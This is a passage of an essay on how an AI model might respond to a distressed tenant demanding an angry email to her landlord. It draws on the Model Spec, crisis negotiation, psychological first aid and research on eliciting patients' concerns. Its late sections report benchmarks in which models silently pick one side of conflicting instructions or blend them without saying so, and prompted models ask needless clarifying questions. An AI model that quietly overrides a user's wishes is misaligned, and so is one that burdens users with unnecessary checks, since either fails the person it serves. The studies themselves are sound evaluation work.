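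OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, addresses the tenant's situation almost directly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that uses an angry email as an example of something a user might regret on reflection. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of what she will decide as a decision she has made. OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails people in situations they did not anticipate. It also says that a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

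In terms of the four targets, OpenAI treats the calm and informed ordering as a reason for the model to speak up, but leaves the decision to the user as she is now. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people and then letting them make their mistake.

The edition from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025), already told the assistant to notice when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask if necessary. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files because the assistant misunderstood. The newer passage also covers an assistant that understands the request perfectly but expects the user to regret it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links the revision to models taking more consequential actions, which require them to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

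*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the Spec's new rules on memory, the model should keep what a user said apart from what it has inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction from the user. So the assistant must not refuse to send the tenant's email merely because it inferred from the earlier remark about the school that the flat comes first. It may still ask, since under the Spec the model should also state its assumption or check when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. Cornelißen gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

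In another of the Spec's examples, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in her message to colleagues. By the same reasoning, the model should leave the daughter's school out of an email to the landlord unless the tenant wants it mentioned.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The angry email may be one such example, since few people would object to a short question before sending it. A harder case is a tenant who has heard and understood the warning and says "send it" again. Under OpenAI's passage, her decision would normally stand. Askell and Carlsmith leave Claude to weigh autonomy against wellbeing, so two careful readers of the constitution could disagree about what Claude should do.

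### The charges of paternalism and abandonment

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for their own good. The charge applies to any assistant that puts another ordering ahead of the one the tenant expresses tonight, even if it believes the other ordering is also hers. OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons for having models follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result.

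The objection is stronger for distressed people than it may first appear. An eviction can keep someone frightened for weeks while she has to make important decisions. A rule that discounted her word whenever she was upset would deny her a say for most of that time. It would also fall most heavily on the people with the most to be upset about. Because of the empathy gap, anyone judging her from a calm state is also likely to underrate what she is facing. A widely used model would repeat any such bias across many conversations.

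John Stuart Mill, who usually opposed paternalism, gave a partial reply in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought an officer could pull him back without violating his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later developed a similar idea, now called *soft paternalism*, which permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or briefly to find out whether it is.

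Asking the tenant one question before sending the email is well within soft paternalism, and so is telling her that the landlord could show the email to a court, which she may not know. A helper could stretch Mill's exception for excitement to cover anyone who swears. The exception justifies checking whether the tenant can think the choice through, but not assuming that she can't.

Critics on the other side argue that an assistant that simply obeys abandons people to a passing state. A friend holding the tenant's phone at one in the morning would not think it respectful to press "send" without saying anything. The tenant will be the same person when she wakes up on Thursday, and she will have to live with the consequences. An assistant that counts only tonight's instruction ignores everything else she cares about. Obedience may also suit the company, since users tend to like being obeyed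 and the company can say afterwards that the user clicked Allow.

Defenders of deference can answer that the assistant can follow her decision without leaving her alone with it. It can explain the risk, write the draft and stay in the conversation whatever she chooses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which takes more than compliance. Anyone who expects her wish to confront the landlord to pass is also only guessing.

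Neither charge is an objection to giving the tenant the facts and asking her. They conflict when she has listened and still wants the email sent. By then she knows much of what she would know if she were calm, and her tone may be the only remaining evidence against her choice. That is too little to justify overruling her about an email to her own landlord. The argument changes if the choice could end her life, because she could not reconsider it later, and she may be ambivalent, with part of her wanting someone to step in. Between those cases, the answer depends on how much harm the action could do and whether she could undo it.

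## The first replies: danger, calm and contact

An assistant's first reply to a distressed person is a poor place to ask them to rank what they want, whichever ranking the assistant intends to follow. Crisis workers first find out whether anyone is in danger. They then try to calm the person and earn enough trust to get answers.

Calm affects the quality of the person's answer. *Effective Police Negotiation* (Grubb, 2023), a review of how police negotiators work, collects research on strong emotion and reasoning. Anxious people took longer to check whether an inference was valid, looked through their options haphazardly and sometimes chose before considering them all. Angry people relied more on stereotypes, and very distressed people put feeling better ahead of their other goals.

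### Look, listen and link

Psychological first aid is a method of supporting people just after a crisis, and helpers don't need clinical training to give it. The World Health Organization's field guide *Psychological first aid* (2011), written with two charities, divides it into looking, listening and linking.

Before approaching anyone, the helper *looks* for danger, urgent needs such as an injury, and people in serious distress, who may be unable to move or respond. WHO lists four groups who need more than first aid: people with life-threatening injuries, people too upset to look after themselves or their children, people who may hurt themselves, and people who may hurt others. The tenant wrote a sentence that could mean she might hurt herself, and she has a child in her care.

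To *listen*, the helper asks about the person's needs and concerns, including what matters most to them at that moment, but never presses them for their story. If the person is very upset, the helper speaks softly, encourages slow breathing and reminds them that they are safe, if that is true. Someone who feels unreal or cut off from their surroundings may benefit from noticing their feet on the floor or naming things they can see and hear.

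A helper can keep someone company by sitting beside them in silence, but a chat assistant can't, because the person would see only an unchanged screen. It can still write short, plain sentences and suggest slow breathing. It should also follow WHO's rule against false reassurance, so it can't tell the tenant that she will keep the flat.

*Linking* means connecting people with food, shelter, information, services and those close to them. The tenant might need a housing adviser and perhaps a crisis line. WHO expects people to feel more in control once they can manage even a few problems, so practical help can be part of calming someone. Starting to draft the email might calm the tenant more than a breathing exercise she didn't ask for.

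### Emergency calls

Emergency call-takers have to do much of this within seconds. They need an address before almost anything else, so that they can send a crew even if the line goes dead. The caller usually wants to describe what has happened, and may be too frightened to give the address correctly. An old D Magazine article on emergency services in Dallas describes callers so upset that they gave the wrong address.

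Dispatchers learn a technique called *repetitive persistence*, which the American doctor Jeff Clawson promoted. The call-taker repeats one short instruction with a reason, such as "Tell me the address so I can send the ambulance," in the same words and the same even tone. WHO similarly advises helpers to repeat information until they are sure people have understood it. Frightened people can often cooperate. In Swedish medical emergency calls, Karl Hedman found that callers routinely followed instructions to check a patient's breathing and pulse and to give basic first aid.

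Cooperation can break down when callers don't see why someone is questioning them. On 5 January 1984, Larry Boff rang the Dallas fire department because his stepmother was struggling to breathe. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nurse argued, and woman died*, the nurse screening calls insisted on speaking to the stepmother, although Boff tried to explain that she couldn't talk. When he asked why no ambulance was coming, the nurse replied that crews went out only for life-threatening emergencies, and he said this was one. The nurse then passed him to a supervisor, who told him to answer her questions and threatened to hang up if he swore again.

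Boff hung up. Six minutes later his roommate called back and had the same difficulties. The nurse sent an ambulance only after hearing that the two men thought the stepmother was dead. It arrived twelve minutes after the first call began, and the paramedics pronounced her dead.

The fire department admitted that its staff had handled the call incorrectly. But Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) analysed the conversation in detail in *When words fail* and argue that both sides produced the failure together through ordinary habits of conversation, because the effect of a remark depends on what came before it and how the other person takes it. As *Simple words that save lives* (2019) puts it, Boff "didn't hear that the nurse's questions were about help". Asking to speak to the patient is a reasonable way to find out how ill she is, but it can sound like a refusal to a man who has just said that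 she can't talk. When he then argues, he sounds uncooperative to the nurse.

The supervisor on the call treated swearing as bad manners, but another Dallas supervisor told reporters that it was usually a sign of crisis. An assistant could make the same mistake with the tenant if it responded to her language before addressing her situation.

Questions can also distract from danger when nobody is arguing. *Something really weird has happened* (Garcia, 2015) analyses an emergency call that ended in tragedy after the caller failed to convince the call-taker that her request was urgent. Details such as who she was and where she was calling from kept obscuring the possible danger. An assistant could similarly lose sight of the tenant's sentence about the night if it opened by asking for the date of her eviction notice, the terms of her tenancy and the size of the deposit.

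### The negotiator's stairway

Police negotiators sometimes have hours to talk with someone. The FBI's *Behavioral Change Stairway Model* has five steps: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change. Active listening includes paraphrasing what the person says, naming their emotions, asking open questions and leaving pauses. The Week's *6 hostage negotiation techniques that will get you what you want* describes empathy as what the negotiator feels, and rapport as the point where the other person feels it in return. The negotiator recommends a course of action only after reaching that point. The method began with hostage-taking, but most negotiators now spend their time with people in personal crisis. In Grubb's research, 51% of cases involved a threat of suicide.

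Wells, an experienced negotiator, writes in *Transitions in negotiation* that the staircase has been useful in training. It is much less certain that the steps must come in that order. Grubb concludes that nobody has yet validated a model of effective negotiation, and that the field has often relied on anecdote and observation. Some of the support for starting with the relationship comes from psychotherapy, where a meta-analysis of 24 studies found a correlation of 0.26 between the quality of the relationship and the outcome. That corresponds to about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and the studies were of people who had gone to a therapist rather than people in a crisis negotiation.

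Researchers at the University of Twente tested the order of the stages using a revised stairway of empathy, rapport, trust and influence. According to this version, behaviour changes only after all the earlier stages have succeeded. CREST's *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models* describes the experiment, in which participants imagined standing on the edge of a bridge while a negotiator sent them scripted text messages. The researchers randomly varied whether the negotiator worked through the stages before asking them to move to safety or asked straight away. When the negotiator worked through the stages first, 55% complied, compared with 32% when the negotiator asked straight away.

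*Theory in practice* (2024) reports 94 participants in total. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point difference would run from about 3 to 43 points. Building a relationship first therefore probably helped, but it is unclear how much, and the participants were volunteers pretending to be suicidal. Still, nearly a third complied with an immediate request, which a strict reading of the model rules out. Asking early didn't seem to damage the relationship either, although van der Klok (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Behavioural Change in Crisis Negotiation*, calls for more research on possible harms. CREST also describes a survey of 84 negotiators in 14 countries, 78% of whom had seen someone change course early in this way.

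An assistant therefore has little reason to delay an urgent safety question until it has built rapport. It has better reason to avoid the stairway's last two steps when the subject is the email. A negotiator knows from the start that the goal is to get the person off the bridge alive, but the assistant doesn't know whether the tenant would be right to send the email. Using her trust to influence her will also make it harder to learn what she wants.

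Grubb describes a persuasion technique that illustrates this risk. A negotiator may first ask someone to put both hands on the railing, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. An assistant could lead the tenant in the same way, through several easy agreements, to "yes, the flat matters most", but it would learn very little from her answer.

### "Help", "talk" and challenges

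Rein Sikveland and Elizabeth Stokoe transcribed 31 hours of recordings from 14 British police negotiations with people in crisis. They applied *conversation analysis*, which examines how each turn in a conversation responds to the one before. The recordings let them study what negotiators did, whereas models of negotiation describe what negotiators should do and much of the research relies on what they remember doing.

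*A cry for "help"?* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2023) reports that people in crisis typically rejected offers of "help". Negotiators made progress when they suggested that matters could be "sorted out" and said how, or when they turned help into something the person could do themselves. One possible reason is that accepting help means admitting to being helpless, whereas anyone can have a problem that needs sorting out.

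*Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis?* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2019) found a similar difference between two everyday verbs. People were more likely to reject a proposal openly if the negotiator asked to "talk" rather than "speak". Stokoe told RNZ, in *Elizabeth Stokoe understanding the psychology of talk*, that asking someone to talk gives them an opening to explain how pointless talking is.

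Both findings come from the same 14 negotiations, so they are not independent. Nobody assigned the words at random, so negotiators may have said "sorted out" when the person was already coming round. "Sorted" is also a very British word. Police Scotland began teaching officers to try "speak", and Colin Harper, who used to run its negotiation unit, recalls one negotiator at a siege who tried it and met no resistance, though he acknowledges in The Psychologist's *Crisis Talk book launch* (2023) that this is "just one instance". An assistant loses nothing by avoiding "I'm here to help", but it shouldn't expect a single verb to change the tenant's mind.

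Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe (2018), in *Overcoming suicidal persons' resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations*, found that some challenges to a person in crisis worked, although guidance for negotiators usually warns against them. They studied British negotiations and American emergency calls, and showed how negotiators questioned the reasoning behind a refusal and built on the answer in their next turn. In one call, described in *The Psychologist*, a man said his girlfriend was going to have a baby, and the call-taker asked whether that was a reason not to jump.

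Harper describes a man on a bridge who threatened to jump if the negotiators mentioned his mother again. They assumed that they had to drop the subject, but Harper took the threat as a sign of how much his mother mattered to him. After they had discussed how to raise it, one of them told the man that it sounded as if his mother was really important to him, then stayed silent. He came off the bridge fairly soon afterwards. The case shows that a topic someone angrily rules out may be close to what they care about most. It can't show how often raising such a topic works, because practitioners are more likely to tell stories that ended well.

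Whether a challenge sounds like interest or opposition probably depends on its timing and phrasing. *Crisis negotiation techniques in interactional context* (Garcia, 2024) analysed a single emergency call in which interrupting the caller and making demands worked less well than making requests. If an assistant opened by asking the tenant whether she had thought about her daughter, she would probably hear an accusation. The same question might be useful after she had explained what happened.

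### Building contact in text

Active listening can easily become formulaic in writing. In *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues (2024) studied 314 text and chat conversations between an American child abuse hotline and help-seekers, mostly children and teenagers. Counsellors made reassuring or validating statements 647 times. In 45 of the conversations, help-seekers reported the best results on every question in a survey afterwards, saying they felt much more hopeful, informed and prepared, felt less stressed and thought the service was a good way to get help.

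These successful conversations tended to contain fewer rapport-building statements than the least successful ones, although they were about as long. The statements were also more specific. A counsellor in a successful conversation might write "I am sorry to hear Mama is sick", while counsellors in less successful ones often wrote "I'm sorry to hear that" or repeated the person's own phrasing. Broad questions, such as "What's happening?" and "How are you hoping that I can help?", were also more common in less successful conversations.

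A counsellor may have offered more sympathy because a conversation was already going badly, so the extra sympathy may not have caused the poor result. The groups were too small for formal statistical analysis, and adults facing eviction may respond differently from children at home with an abusive parent. Even so, there is a plausible explanation for why specific replies went better. They show that the counsellor has read the message, and several help-seekers asked whether they were writing to a bot.

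A specific reply can also bring out something the person has not said. In one example, a help-seeker described caregivers who screamed at them and insulted them over their gender identity and sexual orientation. The counsellor replied that it sounded very hard to be happy living with people who treated them like that. The help-seeker, who had not mentioned being unhappy, then disclosed that they were thinking about suicide.

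Praise needs more care because, as Schwab-Reese and colleagues warn, people may start giving the answers they think a counsellor wants. If an assistant praised the tenant for thinking of her daughter, she might rank the flat first to keep the assistant's approval.

### Which practices have outcome data

Researchers have tested psychological first aid more than most of these practices, but they disagree on how many randomised trials there are. *Systematic Review of Psychological First Aid* (Bisson and Lewis, 2009), which WHO's guide cites, found no direct evidence that it works, though indirect evidence supported its principles. Three later reviews are *We need to build the evidence* (2022), *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Wang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) and *Review of the current evidence base for MHPSS in Emergencies* (Yim,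 Osswald and colleagues, 2026), where MHPSS stands for mental health and psychosocial support.

| Review | Scope | Randomised trials of psychological first aid | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We need to build the evidence* | 12 studies, 1,437 people | 1 | Results mostly positive, but a generally high risk of bias |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 studies | 8 | Reduces anxiety; weaker evidence on depression and post-traumatic stress |
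| Yim and colleagues | 39 studies of many kinds of support in wars and disasters | None in such emergencies | Field reports suggest benefits, without strong evidence |

The counts differ partly because the reviewers included different things. Wang and colleagues counted a programme of four two-hour group sessions for soldiers returning from war, and a trial in which students watched a violent video. In *Psychological First Aid in Humanitarian Emergencies*, a review of 100 publications, people with experience in the field objected that some programmes called psychological first aid had departed from the original model of rapid support. Only 16% of the studies used validated measures of mental health.

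In one of the better-known trials, Figueroa and colleagues studied 221 adults in Chile who had recently been through a traumatic event. Helpers listened, taught a breathing exercise, sorted the person's needs into categories, connected them with support and explained common reactions. A comparison group received only the information about reactions. According to *Psychological care in acute and emergency medicine*, psychological first aid brought slightly more immediate relief (d = 0.30) and fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress a month later (d = 0.42). At six months the groups did not differ in those symptoms. Because the trial tested all the steps together, we can't tell how much the breathing or the listening contributed.

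A smaller trial in Wang and colleagues' review comes closer to an ordinary conversation with an assistant. Forty-two college students discussed a stressful event, and some then received reflective listening, reassurance that their reactions made sense, and suggestions for looking after themselves. Half an hour later, they were considerably less anxious than students whose listener had only acknowledged what they said (d = 0.82). But the conversations were face to face, and the events students discussed in the laboratory were probably less stressful than an eviction.

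Outcome research also supports the rule against pressing people for their story. Psychological debriefing, in which a helper takes someone through the event and their reactions to it soon afterwards, used to be popular with crisis workers. WHO now describes it as ineffective, and Yim and colleagues cite evidence that one form of it may cause harm. Its past popularity is a reason to be cautious about other practices that rest on agreement among professionals.

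Checking for danger first and repeating instructions are among those practices. It would be unethical to randomly assign people to a helper who ignored signs of suicide, and the reason for checking is clear without a trial. Choosing "speak" over "talk" has no such independent justification, so it depends much more on the 14 recordings and is more doubtful without trials.

### Two first replies to the tenant

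An assistant could answer the tenant's first message like this:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. I'm here to help, and it's important to stay calm. Before I can send anything, could you tell me when you received the notice, whether you have a written tenancy agreement and what outcome you want? If you are in crisis, you can contact a crisis line.

Or it could write:

> He's evicting you and keeping your deposit. No wonder you want to tell him what you think of him. I haven't sent anything yet, but I can start on the email with you now. I need to ask one thing first, because I can't tell from your message. When you say you don't know how you'll get through the night, are you thinking about killing yourself?

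The reply that opens with an apology is polite and each sentence is defensible, but its sympathy would fit any problem, and she probably can't follow the instruction to "stay calm". She asked for an email and got three unexplained questions, so she may hear a refusal, as Boff did. The crisis line comes last and depends on an "if", which lets her skip it. It may also be there partly to protect the company. Chula Rupasinha, a former police negotiator, told The Psychologist that some of what negotiators say protects the police force, because a family might sue if an officer never told someone not to jump.

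The other reply uses details from her message, is honest that the email hasn't been sent and gives a reason for its only question. It also names suicide directly. Dazzi and colleagues' 2014 review found no study in which asking about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though people often worry that it could put the idea into someone's head. The tenant might still find the question intrusive if she only meant that she would lie awake, but that is a small harm compared with missing a suicidal crisis.

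If she says yes, the email can wait, and the assistant should ask whether she is alone and whether she has the means to hurt herself within reach. It should also give her the number of a crisis line or the emergency services where she lives, and encourage her to get someone to stay with her. If she says she only means she won't be able to sleep, the assistant can start on the draft in its next message.

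## Listing the wants and sorting out the contradictions

Suppose the tenant replies that she isn't thinking about killing herself and only means that she won't sleep. The assistant can start on the email and, while doing so, find out what else she wants. It knows of four wants so far, but one comes from an old remark and another from half a sentence, and she may have others she hasn't mentioned. Asking her to rank the wants on the list won't reveal any that are missing from it.

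### Getting the whole list

Much of the research on what people leave out uses recordings of visits to the doctor. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analysed 264 visits to 29 family doctors in the US and Canada. The doctors asked an open question about the patient's concerns in 75% of visits, but patients finished listing their concerns in only 28%. On average, doctors redirected the patient after 23 seconds, most often with a closed question, such as asking when the pain comes on. Three-quarters of these redirections came after the first concern, and redirected patients rarely went back and finished.

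Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, found no improvement two decades later. In their 112 recorded visits, doctors asked only 36% of patients what they wanted to discuss, and interrupted two-thirds of those they asked, after a median of 11 seconds. Uninterrupted patients took a median of six seconds to finish. Many of these short answers probably came from people who had no concerns to report, so the interrupted patients might not have finished as quickly. Still, in Marvel and colleagues' recordings, patients who had at least one concern and got to finish took only 32 seconds on average.

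Interrupting a patient's opening statement may do less harm than never asking for their concerns. Patients raised a new concern late in the visit 34.9% of the time if the doctor had never asked for their concerns, and 14.9% of the time if the doctor had. The difference between patients who finished their opening statement (15.8%) and those who didn't (22.7%) was smaller and could be due to chance.

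A chat assistant can redirect people much as an interruption would. If it answers the tenant's first message with six paragraphs about the email, she will probably reply about the email.

Asking again helps, and the wording of the question may matter. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) had 224 patients of 20 American family doctors list their concerns before the visit. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor to ask either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything", after the patient had described the main complaint. A concern counted as unmet if the patient had listed it but it wasn't addressed during the visit. Compared with the usual visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet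 concerns. The effect of the "anything" question was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). Neither question made visits longer.

The proposed explanation is that people usually use "any" in negative statements ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so "anything else?" may sound as if the doctor expects the answer to be no.

A British study, *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018), casts some doubt on this. It randomly assigned 21 family doctors to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns" or to carry on as usual. Across 320 patients, the choice of word made no apparent difference. However, only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, so neither question could have helped much. The British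 wording, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", is also odder than the American one. Leydon and colleagues concluded that asking early may matter more than which of the two words the doctor uses.

### Whether people start with what matters most

The first concern a patient raises often differs from the one a clinician later identifies as the main problem. Burack and Carpenter (1983), in *The Predictive Value of the Presenting Complaint*, studied 103 new patients at an American clinic and found that the two matched fully in half of the cases. Patients hardly ever opened with emotional or social problems. Clinicians identified such a problem as the main one in 35 cases, but patients had presented it as emotional or social in only two of them. In 14 they had complained of an unrelated physical symptom, and in eight they had asked for something routine, such as a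 check-up.

But clinicians decided what the main problem was, and they may have been wrong or had different priorities. In Freidin, Goldman and Cecil's *Patient-physician concordance in problem identification in the primary care setting* (1980), patients and doctors fully agreed on the main problem in 47% of 439 return visits and disagreed completely in 27%. *How well do physician and patient visit priorities align?* (2014) reports better agreement, with a full match in 69% of 192 visits and none in 12%. In many of the mismatched visits, the patient wanted help with a symptom that would have cleared up by itself, while the doctor was more worried about a dangerous condition the patient couldn't feel, so those patients may have stated their own priorities accurately.

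These studies compare a patient with a clinician, so they can't show how often people first mention something other than what matters most to them. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* says this happens often and advises clinicians to ask for all of a patient's concerns at the outset, especially when they can't see the patient. This is professional advice rather than a measurement, but it takes little effort to follow.

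The assistant could tell the tenant that it has started the draft, then ask, "Is there something else you're worried about tonight?" She may take this as a request for another problem and so not mention the school, because her daughter is happy there. The assistant could then ask what she would hate to lose. It could also repeat her earlier remark about not being able to move again and ask if she still feels that way, so that she can correct it.

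Asking all of this at once would bring back the problem of the unexplained questionnaire. Some of the doctors whom Marvel and colleagues recorded asked for concerns, said something like "Tell me more about the leg pain", then asked for further concerns before examining the patient. Doctors with extra training in communication conducted 71% of the interviews in this style. The assistant could similarly ask one question, write part of the email and then ask another.

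The tenant may also mention a concern while she reads the draft. According to *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, Danish patients often used lulls in the conversation to disclose distress. In another Danish study, most doctors responded minimally to such concerns and returned to the medical agenda. If the tenant types "she's only just made friends" under a paragraph about the deposit, the assistant should address that before it edits the paragraph.

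### Guessing instead of asking

Even doctors who have treated many people with a disease are not good at judging what patients want from treatment, so an assistant that tries to spare her these questions by working out what someone in her position would want may get it wrong. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes a survey in which doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the patients did. The doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, and the true figure was 59%.

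Relatives know the individual, but they make many mistakes too. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates, mostly family members, predicted which treatments a patient would accept in imagined situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, while guessing yes or no at random would be right about half the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had talked about treatment with them beforehand.

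Some patients would have answered differently on another day, so even someone who understood them completely would have scored below 100%. But this can't explain the error in the breast cancer survey, where doctors were wrong by 64 percentage points about what a whole group of patients would say.

The assistant can list "keep the flat" as one of the tenant's wants because of her own remark about the school. If it adds "stay on good terms with the landlord" because most tenants would want that, it is guessing, as the doctors did, and it should ask her before basing any of the email on that guess.

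### Five kinds of contradiction

Some of the wants on the list may seem to contradict each other. One way to check is to treat each want as the set of outcomes that would satisfy it. Two wants are *jointly impossible* if no outcome the person can bring about belongs to both sets. For the tenant, one set contains every outcome in which the landlord hears what she thinks of him, and the other contains every outcome in which she keeps the flat. These sets may overlap. For example, she could sign a new tenancy and then tell him. The furious email makes getting both less likely, but not impossible.

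People can also seem to contradict themselves for reasons unrelated to what is possible. The table gives a working classification, with a question to test for each kind.

| Kind | What is happening | Test question | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | The words say more than the person means, or something different | "What would have to happen for you to feel you'd got that?" | Something milder or narrower than the words suggested |
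| Two means to one end | Both requests serve the same purpose | "If one of these worked, would you still want the other?" | No |
| Jointly impossible wants | The person wants both, but can't have both | "Is there any timing or version that would give you both?" | No, once someone has checked the facts |
| Ambivalence | The person both wants and doesn't want the same thing | "If it could do no harm to anything else, would part of you still not want it?" | Yes |
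| Change of mind | A new want has replaced an old one | "Is this instead of what you said before, or as well as it?" | Instead |

It makes sense to check the wording first, because if the contradiction is only in the words, the person doesn't have to give anything up to resolve it. Checking for a shared purpose can have the same result. The assistant should help answer the question about timing and versions, since the tenant may not know how a court would view an angry email or how long a deposit dispute takes.

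Ambivalence is easy to confuse with wants that can't both be met, because the person hesitates in both cases. If the tenant would gladly send the email once the flat was safe, only her circumstances are holding her back. If she would still hesitate, perhaps because she hates being cruel, she is ambivalent, and removing the risk to the flat won't end her hesitation. The wish to live and the wish to die in a suicidal crisis are the most dangerous kind of ambivalence, and an assistant should not dismiss either wish as loose wording.

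An assistant also has trouble telling ambivalence from a change of mind when it has only two conflicting messages to go on. Someone who has changed their mind can often say what changed, whereas someone who is ambivalent may swing back. If the assistant mistakes ambivalence for a change of mind, it may act on whichever want the person expressed last, and if it mistakes a real decision for ambivalence, it will keep questioning someone who has already decided.

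Wants can also vary with the situation without the person having changed their mind. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) separates stable preferences from ones that depend on context, and introduces a dataset of 10,000 entries for testing models on this distinction. The tenant may want very short replies tonight and long explanations next week. An assistant that recorded tonight's preference as a change of mind would wrongly keep its replies short next week.

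### Sorting out the tenant's wants

Telling the landlord off and keeping the flat could fall under any of the five headings, and her messages so far don't show which. With the draft on the screen, the assistant could ask, "When he's read this, what do you want to happen next?"

She might answer, "I want him to let us stay." In that case the furious email and a civil one are both ways to keep the flat, and the assistant can help her choose between them without knowing her priorities. The choice depends on which email is more likely to work on this landlord, and once asked, she can probably judge that better than the assistant can.

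If she says she wants him to feel as bad as she does, telling him off matters to her for its own sake. The assistant can then look for a way for her to do that without risking the flat, such as saving the draft until the deposit is back in her account. She might accept that. The assistant doesn't have to find out which of the two she would give up unless she says the email has to go tonight and sending it would put the flat at serious risk.

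She might also write, "I don't even care about the flat any more." This could be a change of mind or loose wording, so it would help to ask whether something about the flat has changed. If she replies that the landlord has been letting himself in while her daughter is home alone, her reason will still hold on Thursday, and her earlier remark about the school is out of date. If she replies, "Of course I care, I'm just so tired of him," the flat stays on the list of wants.

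Ten minutes later she might write, "Forget it, don't send it," and then, "No, do." The order of these messages is weak evidence of what she wants. The assistant can leave the email unsent, since it can still send it later, and tell her that part of her seems to want him to read it and part of her doesn't. If she adds "what's the point of any of it", the assistant should ask about suicide again, whatever she answered the first time.

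### Whether models mention a conflict

To ask any of these questions, a model has to notice that two wants conflict and tell the user. Three tests give some evidence on whether models do this, but none used distressed users, real or simulated, so they only show how models handle conflicts in fairly orderly requests. An upset person may be harder to follow, for instance because she states only one side of the conflict.

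In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave each of five language models two opposing personas at once, with no rule about which took priority. One of the eight pairs combined a risk-taker with a risk-avoider. The researchers then either asked the models whether the two personas were compatible or gave them an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on the horses.

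| Response | Asked directly | During a task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the personas were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned no tension | 4% | 50% |

The models usually recognised the conflict when someone pointed them to it, but half of their task responses did not mention it. The model sided with one persona in 45% of responses, blended the two in 30% and presented each in turn in 23%. It declined or asked which persona to follow in only 2%. Of the blended responses, 35% leaned toward one persona, but this rose to 54% when a second model scored the responses, so the exact share is uncertain.

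A blend like this could easily mislead the tenant. An assistant might write a firm but polite email that looks like a compromise between her anger and her need for the flat but leaves out almost everything she wanted to say. She would learn that the assistant had made a choice for her only if she compared the draft closely with her request.

The 50% figure may overstate the problem for an assistant like hers. Lee and colleagues prompted the models to answer as a single person with both personas, which discourages them from commenting on the clash. The conflict was between roles the model had to play, whereas the tenant's is between things she wants. The researchers also tested only small and medium-sized models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on single messages.

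An earlier test, *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used conflicts within a user's own request. It took 100 detailed instructions and added requirements that contradicted them. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When simply given instructions with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o went straight to an answer in 97.5% of cases. Both models are well behind the best ones now available, but the newer study found the same gap between recognising a conflict and mentioning it.

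The models in *ConInstruct* were also more likely to follow requirements that came later in the instruction. An assistant that favored the latest want in the same way would have sent the tenant's email.

Telling a model to look for conflicts works, but it produces many false alarms. When prompted this way, four older models asked for clarification on 82% to 96% of instructions that contained one conflict, but also on 22% to 53% of instructions that contained none. GPT-4o's rates were 96% and 40%. If one request in ten contained a real conflict, out of 1,000 requests it would ask for clarification correctly on 96 and needlessly on 360, so nearly four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. That would irritate a calm user, and someone as upset as the tenant might leave.

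Neither test covers a conflict that the request doesn't reveal. The tenant's message tonight doesn't mention a school, so the assistant has to connect the email with something she said weeks ago. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested this ability with 3,249 requests from invented users, each with a store of about 2,000 facts. In one example, a user asks the assistant to register them for an exam at 19:00. The store holds three scattered facts: the user's workshop ends at 18:10, they must collect their identification from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. Together these facts make it impossible to reach the exam on time, though none of them does so alone.

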